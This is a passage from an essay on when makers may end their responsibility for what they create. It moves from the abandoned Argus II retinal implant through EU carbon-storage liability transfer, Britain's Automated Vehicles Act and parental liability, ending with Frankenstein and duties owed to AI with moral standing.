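Perk's search for a processing unit suggests that a store of spare parts, or even a public list of who had them, would have helped. A store is fairly cheap to build up while the factory is still running, but it helps only with the parts outside the body, and electronics and batteries deteriorate in storage.

In a source-code deposit, an independent company holds a product's source code and releases it if the maker stops providing support. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022) suggested something similar, a "dead corporation's switch" that would give recipients full ownership of their implants. For an implant, the deposit would also need to include circuit designs, test equipment, safety data and any keys needed to install new software.

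Gislin Dagnelie, a vision researcher at Johns Hopkins University, set up a network of clinicians who still work with Argus II users and are testing new cameras and object-recognition software. With such a deposit of the designs, they might also have been able to commission new processing units, but they would still have needed permission from regulators and someone willing to accept liability for changes to a medical device.

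The deposit would have cost Second Sight little, but releasing it might have cost investors more. If Orion shares technology with the Argus II, publishing the designs would have helped competitors and could have made it harder to raise money in 2021. Releasing them only to approved repairers, and only for existing users, would have avoided most of that loss. The information Doerr's hospital needed had no such commercial value, and Second Sight could have published it online before laying off its staff.

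Common technical standards would let one company's equipment work with another's implant. Pacemakers have standard connectors, so a surgeon can often attach a different manufacturer's pacemaker to the wires already in a patient's heart. In 2011 a standard for retinal implants would have been premature, because few companies made them and their designs differed greatly. Prima, for example, receives its images and power as infrared light, so a standard based on the Argus II's wireless link would have excluded it. A standard format for safety information would have been easier to agree on.

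Public compensation could reach people whose implant maker has no money or no longer exists. But the scheme would have to cover loss of support as well as defective products, since one limited to defects would have excluded Perk and Doerr. It could pay for operations to remove implants that no longer work, but not for parts that nobody makes. Akodad and colleagues suggest using public money to fund support in extreme cases. The US government had already committed $6.4 million to Second Sight's Orion trial through the National Institutes of Health, and it could have made continued help for existing users a condition of the grant.

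### Would these rules have prevented the implant?

Small companies might reply that such requirements would stop them from building devices like the Argus II. Akodad and colleagues report that about 90% of European device companies are small or medium-sized, and that bringing a high-risk device to market can cost more than €10 million. The Argus II reached the American market under a special exemption for devices that treat rare conditions, under which manufacturers generally cannot profit from devices for adults. A company that already loses money on each sale would lose more if it had to fund 25 years of support.

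Patients would bear part of that burden, because people with advanced retinitis pigmentosa had no other treatment. Perk has never regretted his implant, even though he lost the use of it for months. Sheila Nirenberg, a researcher who founded another artificial-vision company, told Drug Discovery News that Second Sight's work was important and "somebody had to do it", but she thought it unreasonable to leave patients in this position.

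The argument that users accepted the risk has some force for trial participants. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer calls the lack of support after early trials a grey area, because participants are told many times that they may not benefit and still agree to take part. However, *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* recommends that no trial begin until money, parts and repair knowledge are secured against the sponsor's bankruptcy. The argument is much weaker for people who bought the Argus II as an approved product from a company that promised upgrades and later promised continued support. Even doctors involved with the implant had not thought to warn patients that the company might collapse.

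The reply is therefore strongest against a duty to fund lifelong support before the first sale. It is weak against duties to publish safety information, list spare parts and deposit designs, which cost little compared with developing an implant. A company could also pay into a reserve with each sale, so that it would owe nothing until it had users to support, and regulators could let makers of devices for rare conditions add the contribution to their prices. Later investors could face a similar condition. When Second Sight raised $57.5 million in 2021, the Argus II had already reached the people it was going to help, and a fifth of that money would have paid for about 19 years of support at the invented rate of $600,000 a year.

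## Laws that set the terms of leaving: carbon storage and self-driving cars

Second Sight could largely decide for itself how to stop supporting its implants, because the law set almost no conditions. Lawmakers have set conditions in advance for two other industries. Under the European Union's carbon storage directive, a company can pass its duties to the state once it has shown that its site is safe. Under Britain's law on self-driving cars, a car may drive itself only while some company is responsible for it.

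A carbon store is not an autonomous system, but it has to stay safe long after anyone supervises it closely. Companies capture carbon dioxide (CO2) from factories and power stations and inject it into porous rock, such as an old gas field, beneath a layer of dense rock called the caprock. Few companies last a hundred years, but *Long-Term Stewardship and Liability* (Havercroft and Trabucchi, 2024) cites an estimate by the UN's climate science panel that well-chosen and well-managed sites can hold CO2 for 10,000 years or longer.

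### Handing a carbon store to the state

Article 18 of *Directive 2009/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lets an operator transfer its duties to the national authority that oversees storage. Once the operator has stopped injecting and closed the site, four conditions must hold:

- All available evidence indicates that the CO2 will be "completely and permanently contained".
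- A waiting period has passed. The authority sets its length, which must be at least 20 years unless the evidence of containment convinces the authority sooner.
- The operator has paid its contribution towards later costs.
- The operator has sealed the site and removed the injection equipment.

To prove containment, the operator must show at least that the CO2 has behaved as the computer model predicted, that there is no detectable leak and that the site is becoming stable. The authority sends its draft approval to the European Commission, which may give an opinion within four months. The authority can depart from that opinion but must explain why.

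The European Commission's *Criteria for Transfer of Responsibility to the Competent Authority* (2011) suggested how to test each point. The operator uses a three-dimensional model of the rock to predict how the pressure and the underground plume of CO2 will change. It may correct the model as measurements come in, because drilling samples only a tiny part of the rock. But for at least five years before the transfer, it should not have needed to change the model's geology significantly. The model's results should also match measurements from the whole life of the project, to within about 5% for pressure. An operator can adjust a model until it fits past measurements, so a long period without adjustments is better evidence that the model's forecasts are right.

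The operator should also show that nothing has leaked for ten years. Inspectors can look for leaks by testing the wells, surveying the rock with sound waves and measuring CO2 in groundwater, soil and air. If the operator repairs a leak, the ten years start again once the repair has proved successful.

Under the guidance, a site can be stable even if its CO2 creeps sideways by up to a few metres a year, provided that this creates no significant risk of a leak. Measurements such as pressure should approach the level at which the model predicts they will settle, and should change more and more slowly. The authority decides how close they must come, typically within 5 or 10%. The operator also runs the model with less favourable assumptions, and any combination that produces a leak should be far from what the operator expects, for example by two standard deviations.

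Suppose a site's pressure is 20% above the predicted final level when it closes, the excess halves every eight years, and the authority requires it to fall to 5%. The site passes the pressure test after 16 years. The five-year and ten-year periods can run at the same time and can begin before the site closes, so the authority could approve the transfer in year 16. But if the operator repaired a leak in year 12, it would have to wait until at least year 22.

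These tests come from the 2011 guidance, which the European Commission (2024) updated in July 2024 to reflect technical and market developments.

Under Article 19, an operator must provide financial security, such as a guarantee, before it injects any carbon dioxide, and must keep it in place until the transfer. The state can draw on that money if the operator goes bankrupt before then. Under Article 20, the operator must also pay a contribution before the transfer that covers at least 30 years of expected monitoring costs. If monitoring a site costs €500,000 a year, the minimum would be about €15 million, ignoring interest and inflation. Taxpayers may have to pay for anything the contribution does not cover, including monitoring after the money runs out.

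### What the state can recover afterwards

After the transfer, the state takes over monitoring and repairs and must prevent or remedy environmental damage. If CO2 leaks, the state must also surrender emission allowances, the permits that companies in the EU's carbon market hand over for each tonne they emit. Routine inspections stop, and the state may reduce monitoring to a level that still detects leaks.

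The state cannot normally ask the former operator for more money. But if the operator was at fault, Article 18 requires the authority to recover its costs and sets no time limit for doing so. Fault includes negligence, deliberate deceit, supplying deficient data, concealing relevant information and failing to exercise due diligence.

Imagine two sites that both leak through old wells 40 years after closing. One operator found its well, sealed it properly and recorded it, but the seal failed in a way nobody expected. The state pays for that repair. The other operator knew about its well but left it off the maps to save money, so it has to reimburse the state. The second case is similar to tracing, because the operator had no control over the site when it leaked but did control what it told the authority.

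The rule has two practical weaknesses. The operator at fault may no longer exist, and proving fault depends largely on records that the operator made. The 2011 guidance therefore says operators should hand over their raw data and physical samples, including rock cores. Offshore Norge's *Input to GD 3* (2023), comments from the trade body for Norway's offshore industry, also notes that this data will be key to working out who is liable if something goes wrong.

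No operator seems to have completed a transfer yet. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/31/EC on the Geological Storage of Carbon Dioxide* (2023) found that, among the countries that reported, only the Netherlands had issued storage permits since the previous review in 2019. By March 2026 the EU had three permitted sites, one each in the Netherlands, Denmark and Greece, according to the European Commission's *Progress towards reaching the Union-wide target for CO2 injection capacity* (2026). All three were due to open in 2026 or 2027. Sites in Iceland and Norway, which also apply the directive, began injecting on a commercial scale in 2025.

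If a site opens in 2026, injects for 30 years and then has a 20-year waiting period, its transfer would come in 2076. Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the tests, or what they will do with a site that never passes them.

### Is the wait too long, or the release too generous?

Nepveu, in *Transfer of responsibility of CO2 storage sites*, argues that a delay of, for example, 20 years adds "basically nil". The operator must already have made a convincing case for safety to get its permit, and monitoring during injection adds to the evidence. Injection also puts the greatest strain on the site, which moves towards equilibrium afterwards, so if the caprock above the gas holds during injection, it should hold once injection stops.

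This is a good argument about pressure, but some risks grow with age. CO2 makes the fluid underground acidic, which can corrode the cement and steel in a sealed well, and the injection phase does not show how a seal will age over decades. The wait also tests the model after injection has stopped, which is the condition the site will stay in for thousands of years. Neither reason shows that 20 years is the right length, and the directive lets an authority accept a shorter wait if the evidence is good enough or insist on a longer one if it is not.

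Industry complains that the transfer covers too little. Offshore Norge points out that "all legal obligations" in the guidance means only duties under three EU laws. The operator keeps what Offshore Norge calls "an uncapped liability" under other laws and under its contracts, which makes projects harder to finance. For example, a farmer whose water supply was contaminated by a leak might still be able to sue the former operator, depending on national law.

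This limit is reasonable from the farmer's point of view, because the farmer was not a party to the state's agreement to take over the operator's public duties. A legislature could also transfer private claims to the state, but it would then need to make sure the state paid them, or the farmer would bear the loss when the operator was released.

Offshore Norge also asked for clearer guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence, partly to make it harder for critics to cast doubt on a site just as its operator applied for the transfer. Operators need to know the standard before they invest. But the directive refers to "all available evidence", and an authority needs to see evidence that a site might leak before it takes the site over.

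Havercroft and Trabucchi, by contrast, doubt that storage companies need special relief from liability at all. They note that, apart from an American law on nuclear accidents, governments very rarely take over a private company's legal liability. They also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost. A company that expects the state to take over its liability may choose a cheaper site or run it less carefully. They think the industry undermines public trust if it calls storage safe while refusing to build without relief from liability, and that insurers can cover the small remaining risk.

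The directive reduces this problem by making careless operators pay, but does not remove it. Suppose a company can choose between an adequate site and a safer one that costs €20 million more. Choosing the adequate site is not negligent, so the company saves the money and the state bears the extra risk after the transfer.

For governments that want to release operators anyway, Havercroft and Trabucchi propose a trust fund that the state can spend only on carbon storage. Each operator would pay fees based on the expected cost of looking after its own site. Under a flat fee per tonne, a company that stored CO2 beneath a field full of old oil wells would pay the same as one that chose undisturbed rock, so companies would have less reason to choose sites carefully.

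American states differ on whether operators remain liable after a carbon storage site closes. Colorado's law keeps them liable, while North Dakota's releases them only from regulatory requirements. Louisiana's goes furthest and can release them from civil, criminal and contractual liability. But an operator there cannot transfer its liability if it broke the rules before closure or knowingly concealed important facts about the site's integrity. It also remains responsible if the state's storage fund runs out of money. That last exception protects taxpayers, but it makes the release least reliable when a leak is expensive.

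### A company responsible "at all times"

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has no equivalent of the transfer to the state. Section 6 requires the transport secretary to make rules designed to ensure that every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This entity will probably be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job.

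The entity's main duty is to ensure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes if it can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. The government has to judge safety against published principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass only on motorways in daylight.

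This duty can grow after the sale even if the car doesn't change. The notes give the example of a requirement that the car keep driving legally if traffic laws change. If the government lowered a speed limit or introduced a road sign, the entity might have to update software that had worked properly until then. The EU's product liability directive, by contrast, creates no duty to provide updates.

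In return, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge" in the Act, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The government can instead fine the entity, or order it to comply with its obligations or put things right. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so in time.

The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, usually with the entity's agreement. An entity that wants to stop could presumably arrange for an acceptable successor or agree to a withdrawal, but it cannot simply quit while its cars keep driving themselves.

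The government can also act without the entity's agreement if the entity has not met a requirement, if a vehicle has committed a traffic infraction or if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test. If it only suspects one of these, it can suspend the authorisation while it investigates. None of these grounds requires showing that the entity was careless. A company that did its best but could not keep up with changes on the roads could still lose its authorisation.

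Under Schedule 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must normally give the entity reasons and consider its reply before acting. In an emergency, the government can suspend the authorisation first and hear the entity afterwards. The entity can appeal to a tribunal, for example on the ground that the decision was unreasonable or was based on a factual mistake.

### When the responsible company no longer exists

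These procedures depend on somebody being there to receive a notice. Paragraph 4 of Schedule 1 covers cases where a vehicle no longer has an entity, or where the entity can no longer be given notice. The transport secretary can then suspend or withdraw the authorisation without contacting anyone. The decision takes effect when the government publishes it, or at a later time stated in the notice. If the company turns out to still exist, it can appeal.

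Suppose a company collapses in 2031, leaving 300 driverless taxis and 40,000 private cars that can drive themselves on motorways. After the government withdraws the authorisation, people can still use the private cars, but a person has to drive and is responsible throughout the journey. The taxis can no longer lawfully carry passengers without a driver. Any taxis without a steering wheel have to stay parked until another company takes responsibility for them and the government authorises them again.

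The withdrawal does not itself switch off any software. An owner who missed the news might turn on self-driving on the motorway and read a newspaper, unaware that the immunity had gone. Section 9 therefore requires the government to design its rules to make such accidental use less likely, and the explanatory notes suggest deactivating the feature remotely. But a collapsed company may have no staff or servers left to send the command. Embodied had the same difficulty with Moxie, whose owners needed a final update before the servers closed.

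One solution would be to build cars whose self-driving feature turns itself off unless it regularly receives a signed message confirming its authorisation. The feature would then fail safely if the company disappeared. It would also turn off whenever a car was out of contact for too long, so the rules would have to allow a reasonable delay and ensure that the feature never turned off during a journey.

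Even if the entity collapses, a 2018 law that the Act amends generally requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate people the car injures. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Paragraph 4 provides no remedy for owners who paid for a feature they can no longer use. They would have to claim from the seller or, as creditors, from the collapsed company.

### What Britain has settled so far

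Most of this system is not yet in operation. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to its guidance on *Automated passenger service permits*. Until then, pilot projects use an older scheme under which the government lists vehicles that can safely drive themselves.

The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the detailed rules, including those on authorisation, between 4 December 2025 and 5 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*). In June 2026 it published ten draft safety principles and asked for comments by 9 September (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Act forbids the government to authorise any vehicle until the final principles take effect. The government may also use the principles to monitor vehicles after authorising them.

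Two narrower parts are further ahead. The provisions on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. From 7 January 2027, regulations will restrict the terms companies can use to market vehicles as self-driving, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports. Neither measure deals with a company that wants to leave. The authorisation rules must still specify how much money an entity must have, how a successor can replace it and who must deactivate its cars if it fails.

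### Why a store settles down and a driving system does not

The two laws differ on what a departing company must prove, who replaces it, who pays and why fault matters.

| | Carbon storage directive | Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Evidence that the CO2 will stay in place permanently | Continuing proof that the vehicle passes the self-driving test |
| Successor | The state | Another suitable company; otherwise the vehicle may not drive itself |
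| Money | Security until the transfer, then a contribution covering at least 30 years of monitoring | Good financial standing, with the details left to regulations |
| Fault | Lets the state recover costs after the transfer | Not needed to suspend or withdraw an authorisation |

Most of these differences follow from the kind of proof that is possible. When a company stops injecting CO2, it stops disturbing the site. The pressure falls, and some of the gas dissolves in water, becomes trapped in tiny pores or turns into minerals. The same physical laws apply each year, so every year without a leak adds to the evidence that the next will pass without one. A seal may still fail, or somebody may drill through the caprock, but the state mainly has to monitor the site, and it can estimate the cost and ask for the money in advance.

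A self-driving system has no resting state comparable to that of stored CO2. If its developer keeps updating it, the software on the road is no longer the version that passed last year's tests. If the developer stops, the software stays the same while councils alter junctions, new kinds of vehicle appear and sensors wear out. Attackers also look for security flaws, and unlike CO2 beneath caprock, they can deliberately search for the weakest part.

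The difference also affects how much a good safety record can prove. Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles driven. If a system caused deaths at that rate, the chance of it driving *n* miles without one would be about e^(−*n*/200 million). That chance falls to 5% at about 600 million miles, so a developer would need that many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system was safer. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take twelve years to cover that distance.

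Developers can gather evidence faster by counting minor collisions and running simulations, and a small update does not make the whole earlier record useless. But an update that changes how the car drives weakens the record, much as a repaired leak restarts the ten-year period for a carbon store. Few developers would leave their software unchanged for twelve years to complete the test. A developer that wants to leave has to prove how well the system will cope with future roads, and even a completed test would show only how well it had coped during those twelve years.

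The state would also find it much harder to take over a driving system than a carbon store. It would need the source code, the test equipment and engineers who understood both, for as long as anyone used the cars. Nobody could calculate a fair final payment without knowing how the roads and the law would change.

A self-driving system is somewhat like a sealed well once its developer has permanently switched it off. The developer could then prove that every car had received the shutdown command, including cars that had been offline or had gone abroad. After that, the developer would have no driving software to keep safe, but it could still be liable for earlier accidents and for defects in the rest of the car.

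## Parents and children

People allow parents to withdraw more readily than any other makers, because children grow into adults who can answer for their own acts. Parents don't have to meet the conditions set for some other makers, such as proving that their creation is safe, as the operator of a carbon store must, or switching it off before they leave.

Suppose a cyclist knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. If the cyclist is five, people will ask why her parents let her ride alone. If she is fifteen, they will expect her to apologise and explain herself, though they may still ask her parents for compensation. If she is twenty-five, few people will think of contacting her parents.

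This change happens because the child takes over responsibility for herself, not because her parents lose control. The parents of a fifteen-year-old have often lost most of their daily control over her, while parents who pay a twenty-five-year-old's rent may still have a good deal. But the twenty-five-year-old can give her reasons, deserve blame, earn the money to pay the pedestrian and decide to ride more slowly. A robot that learns a safer route has improved, but it has not taken over any responsibility from its manufacturer, because it cannot owe the cyclist an explanation or compensation.

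### Liability for what a child does

Under the common law of England and most American states, parents are not liable merely because their child has hurt someone. The child may be liable, but courts expect only the care that an ordinary child of that age would take. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two fifteen-year-old schoolgirls were fencing with plastic rulers when a ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of them in one eye. The English Court of Appeal held that her friend was not negligent, because an ordinary fifteen-year-old would not have foreseen the injury.

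Parents are liable for their own carelessness, including careless supervision. In *Bebee v Sales* (1916), a father let his fifteen-year-old son keep an air gun after a complaint that the boy had broken a window. The son injured another child's eye, and the father had to pay. In *Donaldson v McNiven* (1952), a father had told his thirteen-year-old not to fire an air rifle outside the house. The boy disobeyed and injured a younger child's eye, but the court held that the father had taken reasonable care.

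American courts often follow section 316 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier American Law Institute summary. Under it, parents must take reasonable care to control their minor child if they have reason to know that they can, and know or should know that they have the need and opportunity to do so. This duty fits the control condition, since parents who cannot restrain a seventeen-year-old do not breach it by failing to. Most states also have laws that make parents pay for damage a child does deliberately, usually up to a fixed sum.

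French law is much stricter. Under article 1242 of the Civil Code, parents who hold parental authority are liable for harm their minor children cause. In the 1997 *Bertrand* case, in which a twelve-year-old on a bicycle collided with a motorcyclist, France's highest civil court held that good supervision is no defence, and that only an unavoidable outside event or the victim's own fault can excuse the parents. In 2024 the court held that parents who share parental authority are both liable even if the child lives with only one of them, so moving out does not end a parent's liability. Families can bear this liability because home insurance usually covers it.

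The strict liability ends when the child turns eighteen, so the parents would not have to pay if the girl hit the pedestrian the day after that birthday. But French parents' duty to support their child can continue past eighteen, for example while the child is studying, and so can outlast their liability to strangers.

### The parents of school shooters

American prosecutors have recently charged a few parents with crimes for allegedly contributing to a killing by their child. In November 2021 Ethan Crumbley, aged fifteen, used his father's handgun to kill four students at Oxford High School in Michigan. School counsellors had called in his parents, Jennifer and James Crumbley, that day because he had drawn a gun and written "the thoughts won't stop". In 2024 separate juries convicted the parents of involuntary manslaughter. They were the first American parents convicted of that crime over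 a mass shooting by their child, according to ABC News' *Oxford High School mass shooter Ethan Crumbley's parents ask that their convictions* (2026).

Both parents are serving sentences of 10 to 15 years. On 8 December 2026 their lawyers asked the Michigan Court of Appeals to overturn the convictions, and the court has not yet ruled. Jennifer Crumbley's lawyer objected that the trial judge had told jurors to consider the civil-law duty to control a minor child. The lawyer argued that this duty does not fit a child who plans a crime in secret. The prosecutor replied that the case concerned the parents' "own gross negligence" and did not hold them responsible for their son's actions.

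Colin Gray, from Georgia, gave his son Colt a rifle and ammunition for Christmas. In September 2024 Colt, then fourteen, killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School. In March 2026 a jury convicted the father of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder, which in Georgia includes causing a child's death through cruelty to children. The prosecutor asked for 80 years in prison, but in July a judge sentenced him to 15, as Brumback (2026) reports in *Father who gave gun to school shooter will spend years in prison*.

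Gray's lawyer had warned the judge against erasing the distinction between harm a person intends and harm a person "fails to prevent". The prosecutor answered that Gray's conviction was based on what he knew. Pictures and news articles about an earlier school massacre hung on his son's bedroom wall, and weeks before the shooting the boy's mother had asked Gray to lock up his guns.

Both sons are serving life sentences without parole. Punishing a boy as an adult is consistent with punishing his father for failing to look after a child. The son was convicted of shooting people and the father of arming him, and one person's responsibility does not remove the other's.

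Much of the case against Gray does not depend on his being a parent. A man who gave a rifle to an adult lodger whose wall had the same pictures would also bear serious responsibility. Parenthood adds a duty to notice what is happening and step in, and Jennifer Crumbley's lawyer disputes that part. This supervisory duty ends when the child grows up, but the duty not to arm a dangerous person applies whatever that person's age. Similarly, a robot manufacturer could stop supervising its robots and still be responsible for what it built into them.

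### Where parental duties come from

The law sets when most parental duties end, but philosophers disagree about where those duties come from. Their accounts imply different conditions for a parent to withdraw.

On the causal account, parents have a duty to care for a child because they caused it to exist. This explains why a man has duties to a child conceived when his contraception failed. But many other people also help to cause a child's existence, such as the friend who introduced the couple and the would-be grandparents who urged them to have a child (*Parenthood and Procreation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Baron (2020) argues in *A lost cause* that any causal account that tries to meet three plausible requirements faces dilemmas it may not be able to solve.

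A person cannot undo having caused something, so on this account parents cannot leave just by changing their minds. Their obligation may still be limited. The philosopher Elizabeth Brake calls it "procreative costs", a minimum level of care for someone they have put in a needy position, as distinct from the heavier duties of parenthood. Bernard Prusak replies that the obligation may include love and making the child content with life. If the obligation arises from the child's need, it should end when the need does. For most children that happens around adulthood, but for a child with a severe disability it may never happen. A robot manufacturer puts strangers at risk, so by the same reasoning its obligation would last until the robots were no longer dangerous.

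Voluntarists, including Brake, hold that people become parents by accepting the role. Social convention then determines what the role involves, so the account can easily explain why parents may step back when the child comes of age. It has more trouble explaining why a man whose contraception failed would have parental duties, since he never accepted the role. It would also let a manufacturer withdraw from an autonomous system by stating in the sales contract that it accepts no role after delivery, and people who encounter the system on a cycle path would have no say.

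Rivka Weinberg bases parental duties on the control of hazardous material. Weinberg compares gametes (eggs and sperm) to explosives or a pet lion because they can combine to create a person with enormous needs. Weinberg holds that people who put their gametes "at high risk of joining with others" are responsible for the consequences (quoted in Public Discourse, 2016). Taking precautions does not remove that responsibility, just as a lion's owner is liable however strong the cage was. But the theory requires some voluntary act. Jensen notes in a review of Weinberg's book *The Risk of a Lifetime* that a man whose sperm is stolen does not acquire parental responsibility.

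In English law, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species, such as a lion, liable for the harm it does, with few exceptions. A keeper who loses or abandons the animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. Under a similar rule for robots, a manufacturer could end its responsibility by finding a successor, but not by abandoning the robot or destroying the key to it.

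Weinberg argues that parents cannot transfer their responsibility even to someone who would keep the child safe, because a child also needs love, and "it is hard to see how we can transfer personal commitment". For example, parents have a duty to celebrate a child's achievements, and they cannot meet it by sending a stranger to the school concert. This argument rules out planned gamete donation, although Weinberg accepts adoption as the best response to a bad situation. The argument does not apply to delivery robots, because they do not need love. Responsibility for a dangerous machine mostly requires money and work, which a competent successor can supply.

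### Does a gamete donor transfer the duty or delegate it?

Gamete donors help to create a child they do not intend to raise. In Britain, a man who donates sperm through a licensed clinic is not the child's legal father and owes no child maintenance. Most philosophers who defend donation accept that donors acquire duties by helping to cause the child's existence, according to *Rethinking the moral permissibility of gamete donation*, which challenges their view. They think donors have a duty to see that the child is adequately provided for, not necessarily to raise the child themselves, so donors can pass the duty to competent parents.

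Defenders of donation point out that parents hand duties to babysitters and boarding schools. In *Family Ties*, the philosopher Reuven Brandt replies that these parents delegate their duties rather than transfer them. If a boarding school does not feed a child properly, the parents must take the child out and make other arrangements, which would not be their job if they had transferred the duty.

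Brandt also argues that donors have no right to transfer their duties by agreement with the new parents. Suppose Mary borrows a library book and asks John to return it in exchange for repairing his bike, but John loses it. Mary cannot tell the library to collect the money from John, because her duty was to the library and the library never released her. A donor's duty is to the child and, like a debt, cannot be transferred without the consent of the one it is owed to. The child cannot consent because they do not exist when the adults make their agreement.

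English family law is mostly consistent with Brandt's view. Under the Children Act 1989, people with parental responsibility may not surrender or transfer it, though they may arrange for others to carry it out. But an adoption order ends the birth parents' responsibility, and Jensen uses adoption to argue that transfer is possible. Jensen suggests that a child needs the kind of love parents give, but does not obviously need it from any particular person.

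Adoption is an answer to Brandt's argument about consent only because a court, acting for the child as creditor, examines the arrangement and puts the child's welfare first. Similarly, in carbon storage, a public authority inspects the site before it releases the operator from responsibility. A robotics firm that sells its fleet would likewise need approval from someone who represents the public.

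Hanna (2019), in *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation*, gives another argument for freeing donors from parental responsibility. Fertility doctors are closer to conception than donors are and control the gametes at the critical moment, yet hardly anyone thinks they become parents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation and Sale of Human Eggs and Sperm* (2017), Hanna thinks the best explanation is that the doctors act on someone else's behalf and have reasonable assurance that this person will meet the resulting obligations. Similarly, an employee whose assigned work causes pollution has no special duty to clean it up if the employer promised to do so and breaks that promise. Donors also provide a service to the intended parents, so the same exemption should cover them.

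This argument gives good grounds for excusing the delivery-robot manufacturer's eight engineers, whose employer had taken on the duty, but not for excusing the company itself, which designed the robots for its own profit. It excuses donors only if their assurance is reasonable, and someone who sells sperm to a bank without asking who will use it may have very little basis for assurance.

In the doctoral thesis *Gamete Provision and Moral Responsibility*, Brandt argues that donors must ensure that their offspring have a reasonable chance of a desirable life, but does not conclude that donors are parents. If the people raising the child can no longer do so and nobody else can, the donor must step in with money or care, whichever would serve the child better. The state could therefore require some donors to pay limited child support. Prusak's objection to Brake applies here too, because a duty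 to rescue a child from any serious failure of care comes close to parenthood. But in a country with willing relatives, foster families and public support, the donor would seldom have to do anything.

A duty of last resort becomes much more demanding as the number of children grows. Suppose one family in 200 eventually leaves a child with nobody else to turn to, and the cases are independent. A donor with *n* children, each in a different family, has a 1 − 0.995^*n* chance of having to help at least once. That is about 12% for 25 children and 92% for 500. Donors who take the duty seriously would limit how many children they help to create, and clinics would keep records that let a child find the donor. A company that sells 100,000 robots is closer to the donor with 500 children. It should expect some of its operators to fail, so before it leaves, it needs to set up a fund and a way to learn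 of those failures.

### Frankenstein's mistake

Some writers extend parents' duties to the makers of machines. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and runs away in horror, and the creature later kills several people he loves. The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour argues in *Love Your Monsters* (2012) that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning the creature, though readers usually take the story as a warning against making such things. He cites the creature's words, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend". Latour thinks modern societies also abandon their technologies, and should care for them as parents care for children.

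Latour was writing for environmentalists, some of whom took global warming as a reason to stop intervening in nature. He thought unexpected consequences were a normal part of any action. Under the precautionary principle, governments may act on a risk before scientists are certain about it. Latour thought the principle should commit people to staying involved with their inventions, rather than stopping them from inventing.

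The novel gives some support to this reading, since the creature becomes violent only after people have rejected it. But the creature is defending itself to the man whose brother it killed, so its explanation is not neutral. Latour also uses two models of a good maker, which differ on whether the maker may ever leave. He compares inventors to parents who fail to finish educating their children, but parents do eventually finish, and may then withdraw. He also tells inventors to be as patient as God, who in his account never leaves.

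The Australian writer Clive Hamilton argues that the people who control a technology may do more harm by staying with it than others do by abandoning it. His *Love Your Scapegoats* retells *Frankenstein* with Frankenstein's chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, as the real creator. Waldman stays with the monster, enjoys his power and sends it out to destroy. Hamilton agrees that makers must take responsibility for what they create, but wants Waldman replaced before anyone makes more monsters.

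Hamilton also thinks that faith in later care can turn precaution into a "principle of recklessness". Care does not bring back the dead, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for millennia. This objection is convincing for irreversible harm. A manufacturer's promise to monitor its robots is a good reason to let it release a machine that might scratch cars, but a weak one if the first failure could kill many people.

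Latour later moved closer to Hamilton's position. In *Fifty Shades of Green*, he repeated that Frankenstein's real sin was abandonment, but doubted that people had fully understood the argument (Latour, 2015). He agreed with Hamilton that a group of technological optimists, whose journal had published his original essay, wrote as if people alone still controlled events.

### Duties to the creation itself

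Latour's advice to love the monster covers a duty to the creature and a duty to other people, and the two can conflict. Caring for the creature early on might have helped both it and its victims. Later, however, the creature asks for a companion of its own kind. Frankenstein begins to make one, then destroys it because he fears what two such creatures might do to humanity. On his deathbed he says that he had a duty to make his creature happy, but that his duties to other people were greater.

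Most of the duties discussed so far are to people whom a system may harm. A maker can also have duties to the system itself, but only if it has moral standing, meaning its interests matter for their own sake. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) argues that an AI with the same morally relevant psychological and social properties as a human would deserve the same moral consideration. Its makers would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence and much of its character.

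In an example from Schwitzgebel and Garza, an owner builds a robot with a human-like mind, which costs $10 a month to maintain. The owner later decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription and let the robot die. When the robot objects, the owner replies that it should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject this reply. The comparison with parents supports them, because a mother cannot justify starving her son by pointing out that he would not exist without her.

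The delivery robots presumably have no such standing, so their manufacturer could switch off all forty without wronging them. If they did, the manufacturer could no longer withdraw easily by shutting them down. It would also need to choose a successor more carefully, because a buyer that locked the robots in a warehouse forever would protect cyclists but neglect the robots.

The duties to support and to supervise could also end at different times, as they do under French law. An AI with moral standing might learn to earn its own living long before anyone could trust it not to endanger people. Its maker might then owe it no further support but still have to supervise it.

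### How far makers resemble parents

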